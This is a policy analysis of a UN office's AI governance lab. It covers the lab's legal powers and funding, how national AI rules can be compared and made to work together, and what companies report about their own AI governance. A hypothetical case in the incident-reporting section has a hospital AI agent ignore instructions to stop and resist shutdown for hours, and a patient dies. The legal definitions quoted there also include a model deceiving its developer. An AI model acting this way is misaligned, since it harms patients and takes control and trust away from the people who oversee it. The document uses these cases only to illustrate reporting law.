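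Another finding is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a country that relies on foreign tests may overestimate how safe they are.

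Some of the Panel's evidence is weaker than the rest. The Panel credits UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for the figure of 118 countries that "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", but this is apparently the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which covered only seven initiatives. On jobs, the Panel contrasts a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter. That may well be true, but the American figure is for workers aged 22 to 25, so part of the difference could come from which workers the researchers studied.

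Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The Panel thinks the dilemma is serious but not insurmountable.

It finds that AI laws are fragmented and that some contain "fundamentally contradictory rules", which supports the case for comparing them. But it also finds that the dozens of governance instruments already in use "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The Lab will not learn which rules work if it only compares what they require.

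### Legal powers

The Lab's authority comes entirely from ODET. *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (UN ODET, 2025) lists the office's tasks as advice, advocacy, policy dialogue, coordination and support for the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. The Lab's launch release relies on the policy dialogue task.

None of this includes a power to inspect, license or sanction. *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by ACABQ, the committee that examines UN budgets for the General Assembly, has the clearest statement of this. UN officials told the committee that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". They were describing ODET's relations with other UN agencies, so it can hardly have more authority over governments and companies. Spain's description of the Lab as a "global coordinating body"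 is accurate only in the weak sense that the Lab gets people from many countries to talk.

If the Lab asked an AI company for its safety tests, the company could refuse. National regulators, and the European Commission within the EU, can have the power to insist. The General Assembly could not give the Lab this power on its own, because its resolutions are mostly recommendations to member states. Governments would have to agree a treaty or change their own laws.

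The Lab's papers have little formal weight either. ODET's disclaimer attributes the views in them to the contributing experts, so no government has approved them and the UN has not adopted them as its position. This lets the experts write that two countries' rules conflict, or that one country's rules work badly, without 193 governments negotiating the wording. But a minister who quotes a paper can cite it only as the view of a group of experts, whom ODET did not name at the launch.

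### Staff and money

The UN advertised the head's job as a 364-day contract at P-4, a mid-level professional grade. The head reports to a more senior programme officer, not directly to Gill. If Ana García Robles accepted those terms and started around when the announcement was made in April 2026, the contract would end around April 2027, shortly before the second session of the Global Dialogue. The UN required experience of managing programmes and teams but listed experience of AI governance only as "desirable". These criteria fit García Robles's background in partnerships between companies and public bodies.

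UNOPS has a larger role than the launch announcements suggest. It signed an agreement with the UN Secretariat to run the Lab's operations, and it employs research staff under its own responsibility. It asked for a doctorate or similar degree and five years' experience for the research lead, and a master's degree and two years' experience for the officer who compares national rules. The second post is fairly junior for the amount of work UNOPS assigns to it. The officer is to cover the EU, the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and several regional groupings, keep a knowledge base up to date, write briefs, organise workshops and draft talking points for ODET's leaders.

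The notices document three paid jobs. There may be others, since neither ODET nor the Spanish government gave a headcount at the launch. In April 2026 ODET also advertised for online volunteers to do desk research, help with interviews and workshops, and write up the results for the Lab's study of companies (UN ODET, *Industry Practice Research for the AI Governance for Humanity Lab Initiative*, 2026). The notice appeared eleven weeks before the Geneva meeting where the study was due, which suggests that the paid team was short-staffed.

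ODET could not easily fill the gap itself. At the end of November 2024, its predecessor had 11 positions, two of them vacant. The Secretary-General asked for 10 new posts for ODET, including two for policy research, but ACABQ advised against all 10 until ODET's role was clearer. The General Assembly's budget committee followed that advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. Less than five months later, Spain's cabinet approved money for a research division in Valencia. Spain was probably paying in part for capacity that the UN had just declined to fund from its regular budget.

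The UN's regular budget is unlikely to help the Lab much soon. The Secretary-General initially proposed extra resources for ODET in 2026, according to the United Nations budget proposal. But in September 2025 he proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1% and its posts by 18.8%, according to *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates*, a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development research institute. It is unclear how the cuts affected ODET.

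Spain's €3 million was worth about $3.4 million when the cabinet approved it. This is a lot of money for ODET, whose predecessor received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions from all donors between January 2021 and November 2024, including $1.8 million from the largest donor, the European Union. As a rough guide to what the Spanish money can buy, the 16 posts in ODET's budget request, mostly in New York and Geneva, would have cost $3.1 million in 2026, or about $196,000 each. At that price, five people would cost just under $2 million over two years, leaving about $1.4 million for workshops, travel, UNOPS's services and the support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue that the grant also covers. Salaries in Valencia are probably lower, so the Lab might afford a few more people.

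The Lab could not afford to test the most capable models. Testing them requires engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, large amounts of computing power, and a steady supply of new tests to replace those that models already pass. When the British government set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, in April 2023, it announced an initial £100 million (about €113 million). That was start-up money, not a yearly budget, but it was nearly forty times Spain's whole contribution of €3 million to the Lab. Spain's money would pay for a few reports, a series of meetings, and perhaps a well-kept database of national rules.

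### Is a small unit without powers worth having?

The Lab can compare most laws despite its lack of powers, because they are public and a small team can read them without permission. Officials and companies may also speak more openly to people who can't fine them. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the UNCTAD figures in the Panel's report. An official drafting a strategy could use a good comparison now, whereas a treaty would take years.

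Research on the UN also gives some support to a light approach. *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), recommended that the UN coordinate work on AI instead of centralising it, and that it rely on non-binding tools. The project included interviews with only three experts, so this is modest evidence. Its finding that UN agencies lack technical expertise is perhaps more important, because inspection powers are of little use without staff who can carry out inspections.

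The main argument against such a unit is that it depends on what others choose to reveal. The Panel found that assurance of AI safety rests largely on "developer goodwill". The Lab also relies on that goodwill when it studies companies, so it may end up comparing their promises. Some experts wanted the UN to attempt more. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation (NYU CIC), proposed both a global framework for evaluating the most advanced models and a mechanism for making rules compatible, but the Lab works only on the second.

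Duplication is a further risk, so ACABQ wanted a full map of existing UN coordination before ODET grew. Two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, have run an inter-agency group on AI since 2020. The committee also noted the need for a presence in the UN's regional commissions, and some delegations wanted one in the Global South, which an office in Spain does not provide.

On balance, a small unit is a reasonable way to compare laws but a poor way to find out whether AI systems are safe. The Lab's short-term funding is probably a bigger weakness than its lack of powers. AI rules change constantly, so a comparison is only useful while someone keeps it up to date. Neither the advertised contract for the Lab's head nor the two years of support in Spain's original announcement runs much past spring 2027.

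## Comparing countries' AI rules and making them work together

ODET wants the Lab to compare national AI rules so that a test, safety report or incident notice made for one government can be useful to another. The Lab prepared a white paper on this for UN member states, but no public copy has been found. The method is easier to describe because other organisations have made similar comparisons, and governments and companies discussed the subject in Geneva on the morning of 7 July 2026.

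The UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of that session, opens by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs. A facilitator from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, pointed out that laptops work abroad because there are adapters and common standards, although sockets and voltages differ. The comparison is helpful up to a point. Electricity does the same job everywhere, but two AI laws may have different aims, in which case they cannot be made fully compatible.

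### How to compare two rulebooks

The work has four steps: collect the rules, sort them by what they require, find where they match or conflict, and choose a remedy.

Collecting AI rules is hard because they are spread over statutes, guidelines, technical standards and company codes, and they keep changing. The Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a report by CEIMIA, an AI centre in Montreal, took a year to research. The researchers stopped updating parts of it in October 2025 so that they could finish. New York's governor signed the state's law on advanced AI models two months later, before the report came out.

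To sort the rules, an analyst breaks each law into single duties and records who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, how long they have and which authority checks compliance. The analyst can then compare laws that look nothing alike. *Plural Pragmatism* (2026), a report from the Bennett School, a public policy institute at the University of Cambridge, gives an example. The EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias in AI systems, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, uses voluntary standards and notices to users. The report calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes.

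That claim needs evidence about outcomes, which the Scientific Panel found that governance instruments rarely measure. A government should look for that evidence before treating two rules with the same purpose as interchangeable.

Some boxes in the analyst's table will be empty. A science adviser at the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Geneva session that a country may regulate AI in banking strictly because it already has a banking regulator, and have nothing comparable in other fields. An empty box may mean only that no authority is in charge of that field, so it isn't evidence that the government thinks the field is safe.

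When the analyst puts two duties side by side, there are four possible results:

- The duties are the same.
- One is stricter, so a company that meets it also meets the other.
- They differ without conflicting, and the company has to do the work twice.
- They contradict each other. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A country that made them delete such logs after one month would put them in an impossible position.

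Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT services company, said in Geneva that it is easy to get this step wrong. Infosys had built an AI model to match rules automatically, and expected the task to be simple. But it found that "transparency" had roughly the same intent in the EU's AI Act and in the standards of ISO, the international standards body, but different practical requirements. ISO requires the company to be able to explain its model, while the Act requires it to be able to supply evidence, such as system logs. A table that marked the two as equivalent would mislead an engineer who had to comply with both. Ahmed advised comparing rules two or three levels down, at the individual controls each one calls for. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, made a similar point about applying such principles to a particular sector.

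AI models may well be better at this now than the one Infosys tried, and they could make a team as small as the Lab's much more productive. Someone still has to decide whether two duties are close enough for a regulator to accept one in place of the other, which is a political decision as well as a legal one.

The way to reconcile two countries' AI rules depends on how the rules differ. If the governments use different words for the same thing, a glossary may be enough. If they ask for the same facts in different formats, they can agree on a common form. If the rules contradict each other, mapping them won't resolve the conflict, and one government has to change its law or make an exception.

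### Remedies, from the cheapest to the most ambitious

**Shared terms** require almost no concessions from a government, as long as the glossary stays outside the law. They are needed because, according to the Emirati adviser, no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". But once a shared definition enters national law, it determines which companies have duties, so governments will argue over its wording.

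**Tables that match one rulebook to another**, often called crosswalks, also leave the law unchanged. In 2023, Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published one for their voluntary AI frameworks. Japan is now matching the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with ASEAN's framework, with Singapore as its main partner. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said there were far more commonalities than gaps, and that social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps. This is encouraging, but both documents consist of broad voluntary commitments, which are easier to match than detailed legal duties. Infosys ran into trouble at the more detailed level.

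Common reporting formats require governments to agree on what to ask, but each government can still decide who must report, when, and what happens afterwards. Governments do lose a little freedom, since one that wants an extra question has to persuade the others or add a national annex.

**Mutual recognition of tests** is a much bigger step. A government accepts a test that a foreign laboratory has carried out under foreign supervision, and gives up the right to demand its own. Governments already do this under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Since 2014, its members have generally recognised each other's certificates only at the lower levels of assurance, unless they have agreed on common requirements for the type of product. Governments would probably be at least as cautious about accepting foreign tests of whether an AI model can help someone build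 a biological weapon.

Recognition could also be one-sided, because a country without a testing laboratory can recognise other countries' results but has none of its own to offer in return. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the Geneva session, argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks developers measure, which languages they test in and whose certificates count.

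**One common standard** leaves countries the least freedom. Leonardo Cervera Navas of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, recommended it, citing aviation, where he said the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. That is broadly right, though even the 1944 aviation treaty lets a country notify the others that it departs from an international standard. Most speakers in Geneva wanted less than a common standard. Gill, the head of ODET, said the aim was to build bridges between approaches, not to merge them into a single model.

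Outside the UN, some governments are more ambitious. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release, common standards and incident reporting. They also wanted to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Komaitis (2026), who describes these proposals in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing and reporting but has doubts about the institution.

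### Costa Rica's target for 2027

Bogantes Zamora offered the morning's most concrete plan, which Costa Rica calls "minimal viable interoperability". Before the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, countries would work on five things: shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, interoperable incident reporting, and methods for evaluating AI systems in several languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. Countries could move at different speeds, depending on their capacity.

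Chatham House backed the idea, which it calls "minimum viable interoperability", because it considers the measures technical rather than overtly political and thinks countries can take them despite geopolitical tension. That seems right for terminology and documentation, but less convincing for risk classifications. If Brazil and Japan agree that recruitment software is high-risk, companies will expect duties to follow, and some governments will resist the label for that reason.

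A glossary and a draft incident form are realistic in the ten months the timetable allowed, particularly since drafts of both exist elsewhere, but comparable risk categories across 193 countries are not. Multilingual evaluation needs money and people who speak the languages, and it could easily take years. A representative of Latvia, whose language has about two million speakers, told the session that the gap between dominant and under-represented languages in leading models was widening.

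### What is known of the Lab's white paper

At the launch in May, UN ODET promised a white paper that "maps the fragmented AI governance landscape and sets out policy options for cooperation". It did not name the paper's authors, and the only part of the method it mentioned was the workshops in Quart de Poblet. In June and July, ODET announced two other reports on its news page, but not this one. In September 2026, its *Publications* list had nine titles, none by the Lab. By November, ODET counted ten publications, but it is unclear whether the tenth is the white paper.

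The map is the part of the Lab's work that outsiders could check, but without the text they cannot tell which countries the Lab compared, whether it compared individual controls, or how it chose between remedies.

The clearest account of the white paper's contents is still a single sentence from Chatham House, which gives shared incident reporting and crisis protocols as examples of interoperable standards. That description fits the white paper and not the Lab's other paper, which is about company practice.

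Gill's presentation in Geneva probably offers a further clue to the white paper's contents. He credited the Lab with evidence that governance is shifting from one-off checks of a model to continuous oversight of whole systems, especially as AI agents become more autonomous. He then described the costs of fragmentation and several "pathways" towards interoperability, which he called guideposts, not recommendations. He did not mention the white paper by name, but ODET had intended it for this meeting.

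He named four costs:

- Developers may move to countries with weaker oversight.
- When harm crosses borders, it is hard to determine whose law applies and who is responsible.
- Small companies and researchers, especially from poorer countries, struggle to follow many sets of rules.
- Governments with little capacity may have to copy rules that do not suit them, or lose access to trade, data and investment.

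The cost to small companies is the most plausible of these, because a large developer can afford lawyers in every market. The warning about relocation is weaker, although Marwala (2026), who heads the UN's own university, also worries in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that companies or countries could exploit fragmented rules. Gill gave no example of a developer that had moved, and moving often would not help, because the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based.

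The only pathway Gill explained in any detail was linking different countries' regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out an AI application under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. Under Gill's proposal, regulators from different countries could run joint pilots, evaluate models and share the evidence. A hospital tool, for example, could be tested in two countries and two languages at the same time. This is a sensible intermediate step because regulators who have watched each other test a product are more likely to trust each other's results later.

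Chatham House does not explain what crisis protocols the Lab proposed. Its *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a separate report published before the Lab opened, shows what such a protocol might include. It recommends that governments agree on unacceptable risks in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, define the conditions that trigger it, and prepare technical measures such as procedures for shutting down a model. A shared protocol would at least need an up-to-date list of whom to call in each country, but shutdown powers would have to come from national law.

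### One incident under three laws

Incident reporting is a good test of the Lab's approach because several laws already require it and their wording is public. Suppose an AI agent manages drug orders at a hospital in Lyon. It runs on a model from a large developer in San Francisco, which also offers the model in New York. The agent ignores instructions to stop, nobody can shut it off for several hours, and a patient dies because of a wrong drug order. The developer learns what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday, 11 January 2027.

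Three sets of rules apply. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed, turns this into a number of days. If this developer has signed the code, its deadlines are as follows:

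| Who must be told | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Police or a public safety agency, under California's law, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m. |
| The AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 10 days | Thursday 21 January |
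| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 26 January |

The EU's ten-day deadline applies because someone died. The code allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If the agent had permanently wrecked the hospital's systems, the EU report could be due on 13 January, a day before New York's. For developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, the only deadline is "without undue delay".

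The AI Act also has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, with deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days. That rule is unlikely to apply here, because the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws may well apply, such as the requirement that the hospital tell the data protection authority within 72 hours if patient data had leaked. Ahmed warned in Geneva that AI rules also have to fit with general technology laws of this kind.

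The periods do not all start at the same moment. California counts from the discovery of the incident, and the EU code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's governor described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If the company needed until Thursday morning to determine that the agent had been out of control, it could argue that its New York deadline was Sunday, 17 January.

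Still, different deadlines are a fairly small problem for a large company, and a smaller one than different definitions. The company can meet every deadline by sending the same first report to all three authorities by Thursday morning.

California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". They are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition closely follows California's. The EU starts from the harm done, and covers more kinds of harm. Small changes to the facts therefore change who hears about an incident:

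| What happened | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is out of control and a patient dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| The patient is seriously injured but survives | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No duty | No duty | 5 days |
| Loan software built on the model breaches EU rules against ethnic discrimination | No duty | No duty | 15 days |
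| The model deceives its developer and increases catastrophic risk, but no harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours | No clear duty |

Researchers also disagree about the boundary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of options for the United States, covers incidents that affect safety or rights but leaves out cases where outsiders compromise an AI system. Some events probably fall outside all three laws. The Latvian speaker in Geneva said that people collecting text for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network and had no channel for warning others.

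### What a shared form would change

A shared form would work well for the hospital case. All three authorities need to know the date, the model, and what happened. California also asks whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The EU code requires more, including the harm, the chain of events, and the developer's response. A common core with a short annex for each law could cover all of this. The reason an incident qualifies belongs in an annex because it differs under each law.

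The developer would save some work, but probably not much, since the same few lawyers and engineers would write all three reports anyway. Regulators have more to gain. If they all record the type of harm the same way, they can count incidents across countries and notice when the same failure keeps happening. The Emirati adviser complained in Geneva that no such system exists. When a safety failure occurs in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn of it before it happens to them.

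But a form only helps if authorities are allowed to share it. California's emergency office may share incident reports with the state's legislature and governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign regulators are not on that list. They would have to rely on the office's yearly summary. A government in Africa or Latin America whose hospitals use the same agent would learn more from newspapers than from this summary, which is anonymised and might appear many months after the patient in Lyon died.

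The form also wouldn't change the legal definitions. Companies would still not have to report the theft of weights in the table to California or New York, or the deceptive model to the EU. To close these gaps, countries would have to change their laws or ask companies to report more than the law requires, which companies may be reluctant to do for fear of lawsuits.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on an international meeting on AI governance, lists further problems that no form can fix. People detect incidents too late, responsibility is split between the companies that build and use a system, and the capacity to respond "exists on paper only". In the Lyon case, the hospital might blame its software supplier, and the developer might not learn for weeks that its model was involved, during which time its deadlines would not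 have started.

California's law already contains a limited form of recognition. The emergency office may designate a federal law whose reporting rules are at least as strict, and a developer can then comply by following that law instead. The provision does not cover foreign laws, so extending it to the EU would require new state legislation. It is still a useful model of how a government can accept a report made under another government's rules without giving up its own threshold.

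### What others are already doing

The Lab is entering a fairly crowded field. The best-established common format is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in 2025 to monitor the G7's code of conduct. Developers of advanced AI answer a standard set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. These are easier to compare than separate corporate safety policies, but participation is voluntary and the companies describe their own practices.

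The HAIP reporting framework now has a second version, and the OECD is working out how it relates to binding law. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes where the framework and EU instruments overlap and differ, and presents them as complementary. Bogen, Kerry and other outside researchers assessed the framework's value for global governance in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* and recommended changes.

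Besides its incident database, the OECD has a policy toolkit that governments can use to map their own AI rules. In 2025 it also published a proposed common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria, so even the shared incident form that the Lab seems to favour would not be the first. The Lab would do better to build on the OECD's format than to design its own. The UN and the OECD announced closer cooperation on AI governance in September 2024, according to UN ODET, so this should be possible.

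Research institutes are also mapping AI governance. Ten days after the Geneva meeting, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) described three tools for doing so in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. They argue that countries can achieve coherence by connecting their instruments, without adopting the same rules, which is almost exactly ODET's position.

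The Lab's advantage is the UN's membership, since neither the idea nor the map alone can be much of a contribution. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima code, and the OECD consists mostly of rich countries, whereas the Lab can ask any of the UN's 193 member states to explain its rules and what it would need in order to use somebody else's. A regulator in Ghana or Peru may very much want to know which parts of an EU safety report it can rely on, even if it has no use for a table that matches the EU's rules with Japan's. As far as is publicly known, the Lab has not produced such guidance yet, but doing so would be a better use of a few staff than building another global database.

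### Weaker rules, or just more paperwork?

Critics of interoperability worry that governments will settle on whatever the least demanding country accepts. The Emirati adviser warned in Geneva that a single standard could produce a "lowest common denominator". Common standards and mutual recognition both carry this risk. If Europe recognised tests from a country with lax laboratories, developers would have their models tested there.

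Governments can protect themselves by treating the shared rule as a minimum they can exceed, and by recognising only tests that meet their own requirements. California's clause on federal law does this by requiring rules that are equivalent or stricter. The objection applies much less to glossaries, matching tables and forms. In the Lyon example, a shared form would not extend New York's 72-hour deadline. If anything, the company would probably work to the shortest deadline and send everyone the same report.

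A subtler risk is that once a shared form exists, regulators may stop asking questions that aren't on it. AI agents, for example, raised questions about identity, permissions and shutdown that few people would have put on a form in 2023. A form therefore needs a revision date and someone with the money to revise it.

The other common complaint is that this work adds to the process it was supposed to simplify. Chatham House supports the UN's efforts but acknowledges that they could lead to further fragmentation if handled badly. A new UN glossary would add to those that already exist, and a company might end up filling in the shared form as well as the three national ones.

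Supporters can point to demand from business. Infosys and the accounting firm EY, which audits AI systems for clients around the world, told the Geneva session that companies operating across borders want rules that fit together. Komaitis cites the internet as evidence that separate bodies can run a global system through common standards without a central authority. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because network owners had a strong reason to adopt the shared standards: they could not exchange data without them. Governments have less reason to coordinate, since an AI law can work at home without being compatible with other countries' laws.

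The EU's INSPIRE directive required member states to standardise environmental data such as river maps. It improved access to data and cross-border analysis, according to CEIMIA. But rigid technical rules and uneven implementation remained a problem, even with a legal mandate, a phased timetable and support for poorer states. The Lab should expect slower progress because it lacks such backing and has to deal with far more countries.

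The complaint about paperwork is therefore the more serious one for the Lab, whose likely proposals are too modest to weaken anyone's law but could easily create more paperwork. A simple check is to count the documents that a company or regulator can stop producing because of the proposals. A shared incident form is worth having if it replaces three others, but the critics are right if it just becomes a fourth.

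## Helping companies and governments put AI rules into practice

A shared incident form works only if someone inside a company notices the incident and knows who is supposed to report it. The Lab's second workstream studies how AI governance works inside companies. ODET promised a report on it for July 2026, but no public copy is known, and ODET has not said which companies the Lab consulted. The best public data come from a separate study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which relies almost entirely on what companies publish about themselves. ODET has also promised governments support with implementation but has not named any country that the Lab has helped.

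### From a promise to a working procedure

Suppose a retailer promises in its annual report to use AI fairly, then buys software that ranks job applicants. To keep that promise, it has to assign responsibility, list its AI systems, assess their impact, set up human oversight, keep records and handle complaints. A company can do all of this on paper and still treat applicants the same way as before.

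The retailer first has to name someone who can delay or stop the software. This tends to fail when a committee gets the title but the personnel department keeps the budget, because the committee then learns of the purchase after the contract is signed. A launch that the responsible person delayed, or a product they turned down, is evidence of real authority that an organisation chart can't provide. If neither has happened in several years, the role is probably ceremonial.

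The list of AI systems should give the purpose, supplier and owner of each. It goes out of date quickly because suppliers add AI features to software the company already has, and employees use chatbots without telling anyone. An auditor can compare the list with invoices and network records and count what is missing. AI agents make the list harder to keep current, since one employee can set up several in an afternoon. According to the UN transcript of the Geneva session on interoperability, Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora wanted agents to have verifiable identities, machine-readable permissions and a way to revoke those permissions. A company would still need to know which agents it has before it could revoke their permissions.

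In an impact assessment, the company works out whom the software could harm and what to change before using it. The retailer might check whether the ranking changes with the applicant's name. Many assessments are done too late, after the purchase. Many others cover only privacy, because data protection law already requires that part. Signs of a useful assessment are a date before the launch and a change the company made as a result.

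Human oversight means that a recruiter can overrule the software's ranking. But a recruiter with 300 applications to review in a morning will mostly accept it. Tracking how often recruiters overrule the software helps, but a low rate may mean either that the rankings are good or that recruiters aren't checking them. To find out which, the company can include a few rankings it knows to be wrong and count how many the recruiters catch.

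Records have to show which version of the software ranked an applicant, what information it used, and who made the final decision. They are often incomplete because the supplier holds the logs or updates the model without telling its customers. An auditor can test the records by picking someone the company rejected six months ago and trying to reconstruct the decision.

Finally, applicants can complain about the software only if they know the company used it and whom to write to. A company that receives no complaints may simply not have told applicants about the software. It can send itself a test complaint to see whether the message reaches someone who can correct a ranking or sits in a general inbox.

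These tasks depend on each other. Nobody assesses a system that is missing from the list, and without records a complaint comes down to the applicant's word against the company's.

### The Lab's report on industry

The Lab's "insights report" was to describe how companies apply AI governance frameworks and the difficulties they face. It was also meant to inform discussions on transparency, accountability, human oversight and human rights, according to Digital Watch. Diari Valencia wrote that the work would also cover researchers and start-ups. Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced in April 2026 that the Lab would speed up the application of the Global Digital Compact in industry. This goal seems too ambitious for the report, since no company has to follow it.

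In late September, ODET's news page still had the launch announcement but no insights report. The report, like the white paper, could be the unidentified tenth title on ODET's publications list, or it may have gone only to delegates at the Global Dialogue.

It is also unclear whom the Lab consulted. ODET's phrase "industry practitioners" could cover both an AI developer in California and a bank in Nairobi, whose problems are very different. In April, ODET advertised for volunteers to help with interviews, so the Lab probably also spoke to companies that did not attend the workshops.

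In Geneva, Gill described a shift to continuous oversight, the only public finding that might come from this work. He did not say whether the Lab had learned this from companies or from comparing national rules. He recommended keeping lists of risks up to date, testing systems under controlled conditions, and releasing them in stages.

The finding is plausible and matters for the retailer, whose January assessment may be worthless by March if the supplier has replaced the model. But it is rather general, and the Scientific Panel had said much the same the day before. It would be more useful to know how many of the companies repeat their assessments after an update, and why the others don't.

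### What 2,972 companies disclose

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers far more companies than a workshop could. The foundation is the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters, and UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The team gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, and within each sector mostly chose the companies with the highest market value and the most employees. They aimed to draw about 60% of the companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. Investors could also nominate companies.

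A language model then filled in a questionnaire using the companies' annual reports, policies and websites. It was supposed to answer only where the text explicitly supported it. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries. The team thanks just 14 companies for sharing their practices directly, so nearly all of the data seem to come from public documents.

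These are the main results for the tasks above:

| Task | What the company reports | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Responsibility | A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Responsibility | Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| List of systems | A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
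| Impact | At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Impact | A data protection assessment | 18% |
| Impact | A human rights assessment | 7% |
| Human oversight | A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human oversight | Structured AI training across the organisation | 12% |
| Complaints | A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

There is no figure for logs or similar records. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are better at announcing AI governance than at showing how it works. They are probably right, but the table exaggerates the difference, because companies have good reason to tell investors that their boards oversee AI and little reason to mention an internal register. The survey is therefore least informative about the practical tasks, where information would be most useful.

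Although 43.7% of companies report an AI strategy or guidelines, only 13% say they follow a formal governance framework. Just over half of that 13% cite the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of them operate outside the EU. Far fewer name NIST's framework (12%) or the ISO standards (10%). The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as a sign that companies pay more attention to binding law. That would be a problem for the Lab, which has only voluntary tools. But the Act binds many of those companies anyway, and citing a law doesn't show that a company has changed what it does.

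Larger companies are also more likely to report having an AI strategy. Among those worth $50 billion or more, 60% do, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion.

The study's biggest weakness is that companies may do things they don't report. A company that reports no impact assessment, for example, may have done several and kept them private. The study mostly distinguishes between not reporting an assessment and not doing one, but readers easily miss the difference. In an article about the findings, Thomson Reuters wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", when the data show only that 72% don't report any.

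Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The share of companies that follow a framework is 28.7% in one place, but 13% fits the rest of the text. In the summary, the 7% for human rights assessments is a share of the companies that do any assessment, and Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* repeated this. In the detailed chapters, it is a share of all companies, which is more likely to be correct. The 7% would be about 60 companies on the first reading and about 210 on the second.

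The sample also includes only 48 companies from Africa, compared with 1,279 from Asia, so it can't support firm conclusions about African business. Start-ups are mostly missing because of how the team chose companies. The team analysed the tone of more than 15,000 free-text answers and found about 92% neutral. Since a language model had filled in most of the questionnaires, the neutral tone may reflect the model's style as much as the companies' caution.

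### What workshops can add

Companies rarely publish accounts of controls that failed, but an employee may describe one to a small group if the organisers promise not to quote anyone by name. For example, the UNESCO study covers Infosys in a case study on AI skills training, but in Geneva, Syed Ahmed volunteered that the company had tried and failed to match AI rules automatically. His account is more useful than the case study to anyone who wants to try the same thing.

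Discussions also reveal attitudes that companies are unlikely to state in their annual reports. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) reported on a discussion about companies outside the technology sector. It concluded that the prevailing view treats AI governance as compliance or an obstacle to innovation. The participants wanted organisations to help develop AI governance rather than have it imposed from outside.

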